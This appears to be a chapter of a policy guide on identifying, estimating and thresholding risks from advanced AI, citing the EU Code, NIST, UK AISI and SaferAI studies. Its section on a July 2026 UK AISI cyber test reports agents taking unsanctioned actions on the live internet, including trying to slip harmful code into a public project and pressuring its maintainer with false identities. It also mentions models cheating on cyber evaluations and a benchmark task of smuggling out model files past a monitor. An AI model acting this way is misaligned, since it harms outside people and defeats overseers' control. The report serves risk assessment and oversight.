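The candidate harms are not specific to one model, so the next step is to work out which of them this model could cause. The EU Code provides a three-part checklist for this. It lists 14 capabilities, such as finding weaknesses in software, persuading people or operating without supervision. It also lists 10 propensities, including a tendency to deceive, discriminatory bias, and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties a person would have in the same situation. The remaining 13 entries concern the model's configuration and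 surroundings, including the tools it can use, the number of its users, the level of human oversight, and the balance between attackers and defenders.

All three parts matter because the same model can be fairly safe in one product and dangerous in another. A chatbot that can only write text needs a person to act on its suggestions. If the same model has a web browser, a payment account and a week to work unattended, its propensities start to matter as much as its capabilities. Analysts therefore have to decide which uses to consider. The Code requires developers to explain their assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other systems.

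UK AISI borrows methods from the nuclear and aviation industries to analyse the risk of losing control of a model. In fault tree analysis, engineers start with an accident and work backwards to find which combinations of failures could cause it. In system-theoretic process analysis, analysts diagram who or what controls each part of a system, then ask how each control could fail or give the wrong command. This method can reveal accidents in which every component works as designed.

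UK AISI then breaks each dangerous capability down into the smaller abilities it depends on. This approach led to a benchmark of 50 tasks for assessing the risk that a model might copy itself across the internet. One task tests whether a model can smuggle out the files that contain it while doing a legitimate job, without alerting another model monitoring it. The breakdown gives early warning, since a model may master most of the component abilities well before it can combine them. But it covers only the routes analysts thought of, so a model that found another route could cause the harm while failing several of the tasks.

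### Writing scenarios

NIST gives the most usable template for a scenario, which it calls a "threat profile". It names the people who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks they would have to complete, how the model's capabilities bear on each task, and the harm at the end. NIST deals with obstacles later, when it comes to estimating the risk, but writing them down beside each task makes the scenario easier to check. The ransomware attack on a hospital from earlier might look like this, with invented judgements in the second column:

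| What the gang must do | How much the model helps | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw in the hospital's remote-access software | A great deal | The model's refusals; prompt updates by the hospital |
| Move through the network unnoticed | Somewhat | Monitoring by security staff |
| Lock the patient records | Little, as criminals already have tools for this | Separate backups |
| Collect and launder the ransom | Hardly at all | Banks and the police |

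Setting out the chain this way shows where the model would make a difference. A model that helps gangs get in could lead to many more attacks if most gangs currently fail at that step, but it would change much less if most already get in easily and then fail to collect the money. NIST points out that a model usually helps with only some of the tasks in a chain, and that criminals may already have better tools for them. UK AISI wants to find the "load-bearing" activities in each type of crime, where help from a model would raise the risk significantly.

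One capability can also require several scenarios. NIST gives the example of automated searches for software flaws, which a criminal organisation and a hostile state might use differently. The criminals want money quickly and will move on if a target such as a hospital resists, whereas a state may stay hidden in a power company's network for years. Suspending accounts after a few suspicious requests might stop the criminals but do little against a state that can open thousands of accounts.

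Samwald and colleagues require at least some scenarios for every risk a developer identifies, but let the developer decide how many to write and how detailed to make them. This flexibility suits risks as different as a chemical attack and voter manipulation. It also allows a developer to write one vague scenario per risk, which would be of little use for designing tests.

A more important limitation of NIST's template is that the draft covers deliberate misuse and excludes accidents. An accident may involve no malicious person. The "actor" might be an AI agent doing an ordinary job for someone, and the obstacles might be its permissions, its instructions and the people watching it. Analysts who use the template for every risk can easily overlook such cases, because the first item they have to fill in is the attacker's identity.

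### Ranking the scenarios and recording the gaps

No institute can study every scenario, so analysts rank them by severity, likelihood and society's ability to cope, the same criteria that the international network of institutes suggested in 2024. The ranking is rough at this stage because analysts don't quantify the scenarios until risk estimation.

NIST asks developers to judge how many malicious actors there are, how motivated and capable they are, what tools they already have, and how well prepared society is to defend itself. The EU Code adds features that make a harm difficult to cope with. The harm may spread faster than anyone can respond, set off other harms, be difficult or impossible to reverse, or take only a few people to cause on a huge scale. A ransomware attack on one hospital scores fairly low on these measures, because staff can restore records from backups and send patients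 elsewhere. An attack that disabled hundreds of hospitals on the same day would score higher, even if each hospital suffered the same damage.

To set its agenda, UK AISI considers whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, and whether the most advanced AI makes it much worse. It also considers whether a government research body is the best organisation to address it. A risk can be left off because another organisation is better placed to deal with it, so the agenda does not rank risks by how dangerous they are.

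The final step is to record what the analysts left out. NIST asks developers to keep a list of their threat profiles, explain how they chose the profiles and why they judged the coverage adequate, and plan how to update the list. A developer following the EU Code describes to the AI Office how it identified risks and justifies its account of the risks it found. An outsider would most like to see a list of the candidate risks that the developer rejected, but neither text expressly requires one.

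A list of rejected risks needs only one line per risk, with the reason and the date, because different reasons stop applying at different times. A risk rejected as outside the institute's remit can stay rejected until ministers change the remit, and one rejected for lack of expertise can stay rejected until the institute hires the right people. If the reason is that current models cannot do something, that may stop being true with the next release, so the institute needs to check again each time. Some of the record may have to stay confidential. UK AISI withholds its work on dual-use science (scientific abilities that could help make weapons as well as medicines) from its published agenda, and states that it cannot publish the full scope of its research.

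### Where the official lists agree

The EU Code names four risks that every developer using it must assess:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** a model could make attacks or accidents with such weapons easier, or their effects worse.
- **Loss of control:** people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** a model could enable large and sophisticated attacks, for example on critical infrastructure.
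- **Harmful manipulation:** a model could help distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Developers must then look for other systemic risks. They list candidates from the five broad types of risk, study the nature and sources of each, and decide which are "systemic". To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread widely through the products and services built on those models. Developers must draw on a set of examples that includes discrimination, damage to mental health, threats to privacy and democracy, harm to the environment and animals, and the concentration of power.

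UK AISI's agenda covers six domains: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. NIST's list is open-ended, and its examples are weapons, cyber-attacks, and sexual images of children or non-consenting adults.

| Danger | EU Code | NIST draft | UK AISI agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Named | Included | Included |
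| Cyber-attacks | Named | Included | Included |
| Loss of human control | Named | Accidents excluded | Included |
| Manipulation of people | Named | Not among the examples | Included |
| Sexual images of children | To consider | Included | Under exploration |
| Effects on the economy and society | To consider | Outside the scope | Included |
| Bias and discrimination | To consider | Outside the scope | Not a domain |

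All three lists cover weapons and cyber-attacks. The British and EU lists also share manipulation and loss of control. The lists differ most on harms that build up slowly through ordinary use. UK AISI's work on societal resilience covers people relying too heavily on AI, instability in markets where many agents trade with one another, and threats to economic stability from changes in employment. The institute described this work as a new activity for 2025, although its evaluations already covered effects on society in November 2024, along with cyber-attacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous agents and safeguards.

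Whether bias counts as a risk specific to advanced models depends on how that phrase is defined. A developer following the Code has to consider discrimination, but might then argue that it does not qualify, since much simpler software can also treat people unfairly. That reading would nearly always exclude bias at the second stage. The opposing argument is that an advanced model reaches more people, makes more decisions about them and discriminates in ways that are harder to detect, which makes this form of the risk new. The legal wording can support either reading, so the developer's written justification is important.

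### A fixed list or an open search

If every developer has to assess the same fixed list of four risks, the AI Office can compare their reports and see which developers have done less. Knowing the list in advance lets evaluators prepare tests and recruit specialists months before a new model arrives, which matters when they may have it for only a few weeks. A fixed list also stops a developer from quietly omitting the assessment its model is most likely to fail.

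An open search is slower, and its results are harder to compare because two teams may explore the same model for a month and report entirely different concerns. It also has no obvious stopping point. A practical rule is to continue until new interviews and experiments stop producing scenarios the team would rank highly, but this depends on the team interviewing different kinds of people.

The argument for open search is that no one can predict well what a new model will do. According to NIST, a model's size and the computation used to train it are only rough guides to its capabilities, and people can use a general-purpose model in ways its developer never considered. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* said the new body should ensure that the country and the world were "not caught off guard" by progress in AI, which it could not do by working only from a list.

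Evidence from 2026 suggests that some dangers appear only with time and realistic use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* examines Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview before its staff could use the model more widely as an agent. Anthropic acknowledged that the most concerning behaviours emerged only afterwards, when it monitored that use. Long tasks on connected systems were difficult to test properly in a day. The search for risks therefore has to continue after people start using a model, even if they all work for the developer.

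The EU Code combines the two approaches by requiring developers to assess four specified risks and to search for others. This seems the best arrangement available, but its weakness is that the search is harder to check. The AI Office can see at once whether a developer has covered cyber-attacks. If a developer reports finding no other risks, the Office will find it much harder to tell whether the developer hardly searched.

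### How identification goes wrong

Analysts often look for risks only where tests already exist. By May 2025 UK AISI had more than 80 automated cyber evaluations, while its work on societal effects was just beginning. Testing a new model will produce dozens of cyber results within days and perhaps nothing about overreliance or employment. Anyone who builds the list of risks from the available results will conclude that cyber-attacks are the main danger. That may be true, but the results cannot establish it. Gaps in testing also hide risks within a domain. UK AISI tested whether models would help with crime when asked, but acknowledged that the tests used only text and one question at a time. They would not have detected a scam that depends on a cloned voice or weeks of friendly conversation.

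Copying other people's lists of risks is a less visible mistake. NIST took its scope from a 2023 presidential order, which named weapons, cyber-attacks and the evasion of human control as the serious dangers of these models. Samwald and colleagues took "international approaches" into account when choosing their four risks. Official lists therefore agree partly because governments read one another's documents, and their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had searched independently. A copied list also has the limits of the task it was written for. A developer that copied NIST's examples would have no entry for accidents, because NIST was writing about misuse.

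Developers can also reuse their own earlier analyses. Under the EU Code, a developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe" to an older one if it foresees no materially different scenario, the new model scores no higher on simple benchmarks, and no known difference between the two would make the new one more dangerous. The developer is then excused from some duties, such as giving outside evaluators free access to the released model. This saves effort on minor updates, but a team that starts from last year's scenarios is likely to foresee nothing new, and the exemption removes some of the outside evaluators who might have corrected it.

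Another mistake is to treat risks alike when the evidence for them differs greatly. Fraud, for example, has plentiful records, while biological attacks have very few. Fraud will always rank first by number of recorded incidents and last by worst imaginable outcome. If both risks are labelled "medium", readers can't tell that one rating is based on extensive data and the other on a discussion among a few people.

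UK AISI avoids some of this by using different methods for different domains. It runs experiments with human participants to study manipulation, develops crime scenarios with the police, and plans interviews and field observation to follow how AI is changing society. The results are hard to combine in one table, but readers can see the evidence behind each one.

### The British cyber test of July 2026

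In July 2026, UK AISI ran a routine test and discovered a danger it had not been looking for (UK AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). The test was meant to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which an agent has to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. The institute ran the challenge 122 times with seven models.

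The test was meant to measure capability, especially how useful a model might be to a human attacker. To match what such an attacker would have, UK AISI gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Other evaluators had commonly made the same choices.

On 28 July the institute's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of the test systems. Staff found that an agent had been acting against real people and organisations outside the simulation, and they stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. A review of the transcripts found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its volunteer maintainer, who refused. UK AISI found no evidence that any of the actions had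 caused real-world harm, though it said the margin was narrow in several cases.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. The other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, out of 35. The remaining five models took no such action in their 44 combined runs. These figures can't be read as rates because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and materials for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Most of the actions were also part of one sustained effort by a single agent. UK AISI cautions that it cannot yet say how likely such conduct is in other settings.

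The institute had found a propensity, since the agents had no instruction to deceive anyone and were trying to complete their task. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the institute regarded the Mythos 5 episode as its clearest example of an agent showing sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instruction. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not break out of a sealed environment.

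In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within the rules, but agents also acted this way when they had everything they needed to solve it properly. UK AISI is also unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real and how far it believed they were part of a fictional exercise. These caveats affect any estimate of how likely the behaviour is, but they do not justify leaving it off a list of risks, because a scenario only has to be plausible to be included.

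The institute was already partly aware of the danger. Its May 2025 agenda covered systems that take harmful action without meaningful human oversight, and on 21 July 2026, a week before the alert, UK AISI had reported that it found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The EU Code's checklist of propensities, by then a year old, included deceiving people, disregarding legal duties and colluding with other AI systems. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), a response to NIST's first draft, had called for attention to harm spreading through networks of agents, though in the context of misuse.

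The institute seems to have lacked a scenario that combined these elements in its own test. Staff had considered the risk of internet access and judged it acceptable for earlier models, but the institute said "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced." Staff expected the agents to download tools from the internet and did not anticipate that they would use it to approach real people. They also had not explicitly told the agents to avoid this, because such instructions had not seemed necessary for models trained to behave well.

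This kind of exclusion needs an expiry date. The reason for accepting open internet access depended on what models could do at the time, so it became a little less sound with each new model. Adding a note to the original decision that required someone to reconsider it for every new generation of models would have taken almost no effort. Reviewers might not have predicted the false identities, but they would have asked what a more capable and persistent agent could do with the connection.

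UK AISI has since changed how it runs such tests. Staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default, and the institute is building finer controls over what agents can reach from its cyber ranges. It is introducing monitoring that can flag or block actions during a test, and extra checks that each task can be solved in the intended way. Evaluation designers are to assume that a capable model may try to go beyond what it is allowed to do, and to limit in advance how far it could get. The institute is also checking past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed, and plans an independent review with METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

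The incident also led UK AISI to develop a new evaluation, which it published on 28 September, two months after the agent surprised its staff. The evaluation looks for unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulation, so staff can compare models without exposing anyone outside the institute to the attacks. UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted them more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

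## Estimating how large a risk is

Analysts estimate the size of a risk by judging how often people would attempt a given risk scenario, how often they would succeed, and how much damage each success would do. They do this for a world with the model and for a world without it, and the difference is the risk the model adds.

### From a scenario to a yearly loss

Few people can estimate how likely a whole cyber-attack is to succeed, but a specialist can often make a reasonable guess about one step. Analysts therefore split the scenario into steps and give each a probability. In the ransomware attack on a hospital, the gang has to complete four steps. The numbers in this example are invented.

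| Step | Chance without the model | Chance with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 20% | 40% |
| Move through it unnoticed | 40% | 50% |
| Lock the patient records | 50% | 50% |
| Collect the ransom | 50% | 50% |
| Whole attack | 2% | 5% |

Each figure is the chance that a gang completes the step if it has completed the earlier ones, so the chance of completing the whole attack is the product of all four. Without the model, that is 20% × 40% × 50% × 50%, or 2%. The model doubles the chance of getting in and slightly increases the chance of moving around, so the chance of completing the attack rises to 5%.

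The analyst then combines the chance of success with the number of attempts and the cost of each success:

Expected yearly loss = attempts per year × chance of success × loss per success

Suppose that 100 criminal groups each make two extortion attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $50m. The 200 attempts produce an average of four successes, so the expected loss is $200m a year. "Expected" means the average over many years, and the loss in any one year may be much higher or lower.

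To use a test result in the estimate, the analyst needs a rule that links a model's score to the chance of success. Suppose the success rate is 2% plus 5% times the model's score on a set of hacking tasks. A model that scores 60% adds three percentage points, which gives the same 5% as in the table. At that rate there are ten successes a year and the expected loss is $500m, which is $300m more than without the model.

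Easier attacks may also attract more attempts. If attempts double to 400, 20 succeed and the expected loss is $1bn, an increase of $800m. An analyst who considered only the success rate would miss $500m of that increase.

The calculation so far assumes that every gang can use the model freely. If the developer's safeguards limited the model's help to one attempt in five, the average success rate would be 2.6%. The expected loss from the original 200 attempts would then be $260m, including $60m added by the model, which is the residual risk.

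The expected loss that the new model adds also depends on what else the gangs could use. If they already had a free model that scores 50%, their success rate without the new model would be 4.5% and the expected loss would be $450m. The new model would then add $50m instead of $300m, even though its abilities are the same.

The estimate also depends on how the analyst defines success. In the table, half of the attacks that lock a hospital's records end without a ransom, and the formula counts them as failures. Without the model, four attacks a year earn the gang nothing but still leave a hospital without access to its records. An analyst who wants to measure harm to hospitals should end the chain when the gang locks the records.

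### Which input matters most

Because the formula multiplies its inputs, doubling any one of them doubles the total. The inputs that matter most are therefore those whose estimates could be wrong by the largest factor. A sensitivity test shows this by changing one input at a time and holding the others fixed. The table starts from the case with 400 attempts, in which the model adds $800m. The ranges are again invented.

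| Input | Central value | Range tried | Yearly loss the model adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per success | $50m | $10m to $250m | $160m to $4bn |
| Attempts with the model | 400 | 200 to 800 | $300m to $1.8bn |
| Percentage points that a perfect score would add | 5 | 2.5 to 7.5 | $500m to $1.1bn |
| The model's score | 60% | 50% to 70% | $700m to $900m |

On these figures, the model's score affects the estimate least, although it is the input that an institute can measure best. Running the test again with more attempts might narrow the range in the last row. Better records of what past attacks cost would improve the estimate far more, and collecting them doesn't require access to an unreleased model.

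The result depends on the ranges, which are themselves judgements. An insurer with good data might be confident that the average loss was between $45m and $55m, so the number of attempts would matter most. Changing one input at a time can also hide inputs that move together. If attacks became easier, a gang might attack more often and choose richer victims, raising both attempts and losses.

### Ranges and rare, extreme losses

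An estimate should come with a range, but multiplying all the low values together and all the high values together makes the range too wide, because the inputs are unlikely to all be at their lowest or all at their highest at the same time. In the example, this method would give a range of $65m to $14.5bn a year.

The usual solution is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each input according to how likely the analyst thinks that value is, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. If the inputs vary independently and each is as likely to be half its central value as double it, nine out of ten simulated total losses would fall between roughly $170m and $6bn. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a method called FAIR, which uses such simulations to express an organisation's cyber risk in money.

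Half of the simulated losses would be below about $1bn, but the average would be about $1.8bn because a few very large losses pull it up. Two analysts could therefore report "$1bn" and "$1.8bn" from the same simulation, so readers need to know whether a figure is the median or the average.

Rare, large losses cause a more serious problem when analysts estimate from past records. An average loss of $50m could mean that every successful attack costs about $50m. It could also mean that 99 in 100 cost $10m and the other costs about $4bn, perhaps because it spreads to hundreds of hospitals. With four successful attacks a year, there is a two-in-three chance that a decade of records will contain no $4bn loss. The analyst would then estimate the average at $10m, a fifth of the true figure.

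For losses like these, it may be more useful to report the probability of a disaster than the average loss. In the example, the chance of at least one $4bn loss in a year is about 4% without the model and about 18% if the model raises the number of successes to 20. A finance ministry that could cover a $1bn loss every year might be unable to cope with $4bn at once, and the expected loss would not reflect this.

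### What cyber experts estimated

For real models, the hardest thing to estimate is how a test score relates to the chance of success. No records connect the two, so researchers ask specialists for estimates through a set procedure called expert elicitation. SaferAI, a research organisation, tried this on a small scale in early 2025 in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). The study covered only the step of an attack on a large company in which a criminal group creates and installs malicious software.

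The researchers used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles with a record of how quickly the fastest human team solved each one. They chose five puzzles, which had taken those teams between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours. For each puzzle, they asked the experts to estimate the group's chance of success with a model that could solve that puzzle but nothing harder. The experts knew that professional forecasters had put the chance at 25% without a model. They gave, discussed and revised each estimate within 15 minutes.

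The experts thought the models of the time would raise the chance to between 30% and 35%, and a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to between 40% and 65%. Only seven experts answered all the questions, and Murray and colleagues excluded the answers of two people who had misunderstood the question.

The second range was wide largely because the experts' two discussion groups disagreed about what the score meant, so a more precise score would not have settled the matter. One group reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that solves difficult technical problems would help them a great deal. The other pointed out that the puzzles are neat and isolated, while real malicious software has to work amid many connected problems. Murray and colleagues concluded that building more puzzles of the same kind would not help, and recommended experiments that directly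 measure how much a model helps people with a realistic task.

Two of the named participants worked at UK AISI but did not represent it, so the result is not an official British estimate.

In December 2025, SaferAI published a much larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). It models nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing (tricking people with fake messages) to espionage by the most capable states. For each kind, it estimates the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. This is the formula above, with the number of attempts split into attackers and attempts per attacker. The steps of each attack come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of 14 aims that hackers pursue, such as gaining access or stealing data.

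The researchers approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The nine worked on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For each input, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The scenario needed 50 such estimates from each person, and the process takes weeks or months.

Murray and colleagues had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different cyber experts to estimate the other eight scenarios. This saves a great deal of time, but the model estimated a lower risk than the human experts did in the one scenario that both assessed. Its probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average. Its figures for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiply, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was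 in some cases more than ten times the model's.

The simulations suggested that the best models of October 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimated risk fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could hinder skilled attackers. Part of the drop in these estimates also came from the method, because the experts gave narrower ranges than the ones they started from, which removed some extreme values and lowered the average.

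Murray and colleagues also worked out how much each input contributed to the change in risk. In dollars, the answer depends on the order of the calculation. In the invented example, raising the success rate first adds $300m and then doubling the attempts adds $500m. In the opposite order, the attempts add $200m and the success rate adds $600m. The researchers avoid this problem by using logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The success rate grew by a factor of 2.5 and the attempts by a factor of 2, so the success rate accounts for 57% of the increase in either order. In their own nine scenarios, no single input was the main cause in every case.

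Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. They assumed that attackers had full access to the models and that defenders did not improve their defences in response, both of which push the estimates up. The results are also dated, since the best model in their study solved 55% of the Cybench puzzles. They ran a second set of simulations for a model that could solve nearly all the test problems, and the estimated risks were considerably higher. This second set is probably the better guide to the models of late 2026.

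### What forecasters said about biological risk

There are no past cases of an epidemic caused with the help of AI, so estimates of this risk depend even more on judgement. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-governmental research organisation. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028.

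The median expert put the chance of an event that kills at least 100,000 people at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a written test about solving laboratory problems. That is an increase from at least 300 expected deaths a year to at least 1,500.

The survey also covered safeguards. If AI allowed half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert expected the yearly risk to be 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if developers also protected their models against misuse and the law required companies that sell synthetic genetic material to check their customers and orders. On these figures, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. This assumes that both measures are in place, and AI developers do not control whether the law is passed.

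Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and a partner organisation found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

The same institute later ran a survey in which it could compare some of the forecasts with a measured result. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the outcome of a laboratory trial. In the trial, another organisation, Active Site, had randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025. The novices had eight weeks to complete three basic tasks in molecular biology.

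The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete all three tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Virologists were the least accurate, with median predictions of 30% and 40%, while superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%. The groups were small, so this is only weak evidence that skill in forecasting matters more than knowledge of the subject.

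Forecasters in the first survey underestimated how soon a model would do well on a written test, while those in the second overestimated how much models would help beginners with laboratory work. An estimate that goes straight from a test score to a yearly risk depends on the connection between the two, which seems to be its least reliable part.

Parry and colleagues also asked about the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The median answer was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median fell to 0.2%. Their answers were much closer together than before when they considered possible results of future trials. Some of the original disagreement was therefore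 about facts that an experiment could supply.

A survey may not show how forecasters reached their conclusion. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) set out the steps for one scenario, in which an individual or a group of up to five people deliberately starts an epidemic. He multiplied six inputs: the number of people at each level of training, the share who could do the laboratory work, the share who would escape detection, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attempt would start an epidemic, and the number of people who would die.

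He then supposed that AI could help plan an attack, and that a trial had found that AI enabled a further 10% of science graduates to do the laboratory work. In his model, the number of people able to carry out an attack grows elevenfold, but the yearly chance of an epidemic grows about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%. The chance grows less than the number of people because he assumed that the newly capable people would be less likely to try than trained biologists. Scaling the risk with the number of capable people would therefore have overestimated it.

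The higher risk corresponds to about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, which Righetti values at roughly $100bn. This conversion prices each life at a little over $8m, which is itself a value judgement. His 90% range for expected deaths in the AI scenario runs from 1,200 to 305,000 a year. Six subject experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave a middle estimate of 8,000 deaths, compared with his 14,000, and similarly wide ranges. They were all filling in the same model, which makes their broad agreement less reassuring.

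### Whether to use numbers at all

Critics of numerical estimates can cite all of these results. Analysts of aircraft failures have long records to learn from, but there is no record of AI-enabled catastrophes, and forecasters can learn little from events that almost never happen. Ten years without a human-caused epidemic would be consistent with a yearly risk of 0.005%, but a yearly risk of 1% would also produce that outcome 90% of the time, so it would take decades to tell good forecasters from bad ones.

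The studies behind the estimates may also be weak. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of research on whether AI increases biological risk, describes existing work as at an early stage, often speculative, or limited in its methods and openness. Koessler and colleagues (2024), who favour risk thresholds in principle, call estimates of AI risk "still highly unreliable". Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, warn that estimates for rare or new kinds of catastrophe may give a very broad range instead of a clear line.

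Attackers, unlike mechanical parts, also adapt to defences, which makes the risk harder to estimate. A ransomware gang that can no longer get in through a software flaw may bribe an employee instead, and a calculation based on last year's attacks would not include that route. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* notes that such adaptation quickly makes models built on past data out of date.

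Estimates can also seem more precise than they are. Readers remember "1.0% a year" and forget that the range went up to 13%. A company could accurately quote the lower end of a study's range to defend a release, and a campaigner could just as accurately quote the upper end of the same range to oppose it.

Supporters of numerical estimates reply that verbal ratings rest on the same guesses but nobody can check them. An analyst who rates a risk as "low" must have some idea of how likely it is, but one analyst may mean a 1 in 20 chance and another 1 in 1,000. They can agree on the word without noticing that their estimates differ by a factor of 50. Verbal ratings also hide differences between risks. If "unlikely" covers everything below 10%, a 9% chance of losing $1bn gets the same rating as a 0.01% chance of the same loss, though the expected loss from the first is 900 times as large.

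Numbers also make it possible to see what experts disagree about. Murray and colleagues give this as a reason for publishing figures they do not want anybody to rely on. In the earlier SaferAI pilot, the experts could have agreed that models pose a "moderate" cyber risk. Because they had to give percentages instead, the organisers discovered that the experts disagreed about whether hacking puzzles resemble real attacks. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) also argues that people need quantities to tell when they are getting close to a threshold.

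The reply is a convincing case for writing the numbers down, but it does not make them accurate. An estimate whose range spans a factor of 250 cannot show that a risk is just below an acceptable level. It may still show which safeguard would reduce the risk most, because comparing two versions of the same calculation cancels some of the errors. If the loss per success is wrong by a factor of five, it is equally wrong with and without the safeguard, so the share of the risk that the safeguard removes stays the same.

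Combining numerical estimates with qualitative assessment suits the institutes best. Raman and colleagues recommend this, and Righetti reports that many terrorism specialists favour it because attacks are so rare. For the ransomware scenario, an institute could publish the range, the inputs that matter most, and a written account of what the experts disagreed about and why.

Some dangers do not fit the formula. Murray and colleagues point out that if nobody has attempted a certain kind of attack, the number of attempts without AI is zero, and multiplying zero cannot produce an estimate of what AI would add. The analyst has to choose a starting number with nothing to base it on. For a new kind of harm, such as an AI system that evades human control, even the list of steps may be wrong. It is then more honest to describe a scenario, and the evidence that would make it more or less plausible,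 than to give a percentage.

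## Setting a threshold

Somebody has to set thresholds even when risk estimates are as rough as those for AI-enabled epidemics, because companies will keep releasing models whether or not the estimates improve.

### What a threshold has to state

A usable threshold states a quantity, a level, a way of measuring, an action and a judge. For the ransomware example, it might look like this:

| Part | Possible wording | What happens without it |
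|---|---|---|
| Quantity | The share of a fixed set of hacking tasks that the model completes | People argue afterwards about which result counts |
| Level | 50% | Each new score can seem only slightly worse than the last |
| Measurement | Safeguards off, ten attempts per task, a stated computing budget | The developer can lower the score by testing less |
| Action | No release until named safeguards have withstood an outside attack | Crossing the threshold leads only to a meeting |
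| Judge | An institute with access to the full test records | The developer marks its own work |

A threshold stated as an amount of risk also needs a scope. Koessler and colleagues say the scope has to specify the period in which the harm must occur. Twelve months would suit a company's yearly planning but would leave out a biological weapon that took three years to build. The scope also has to specify an area. American nuclear regulators count people within one mile of a plant when assessing risk to an individual, and people within 50 miles when assessing risk to society. Companies sell AI services worldwide, so a threshold for AI may need no geographical limit.

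Setting the scope also means deciding how directly the model must cause a harm for it to count. Under one test that lawyers use, a harm counts if it would not have happened without the model, but this would include a great many distant effects. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a threshold could cover only direct effects. It would then include the victims of a criminal who used the model but exclude workers who lost their jobs to it.

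A threshold with a narrower scope should be stricter. The US space industry used to allow a risk of 30 in a million each from debris, toxic gas and blast during a rocket launch. It later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is about the same total. Likewise, a limit for ransomware alone should be lower than a limit for all the harm a model might do through cyber-attacks.

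### Compute, capability and risk compared

| | Compute threshold | Capability threshold | Risk threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | The number of operations used in training | What the model can do in tests | The likelihood and severity of harm |
| When people can know it | Before training, from the plan | Once there is a model to test | Only as an estimate, which also depends on users and safeguards |
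| How people can evade it | Train more efficiently, or improve the model after training | Test with little effort, or choose tests the model will fail | Choose favourable assumptions |

Training a model takes a vast number of simple arithmetic operations, and a developer can estimate how many before training begins. For example, 20,000 chips running for 90 days, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would do about 6 × 10²⁵ operations in total, or 6 followed by 25 zeros.

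That model would be above the European threshold and below the American and Korean ones. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's frontier-model law, SB 53, has applied above 10²⁶ since January 2026 and puts heavier duties on developers with more than $500m in yearly revenue. New York's RAISE Act will use the same computing threshold from January 2027. A decree under South Korea's AI Basic Act, which also took effect in January 2026, sets the threshold for safety duties at 10²⁶. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also used 10²⁶ before his successor rescinded it.

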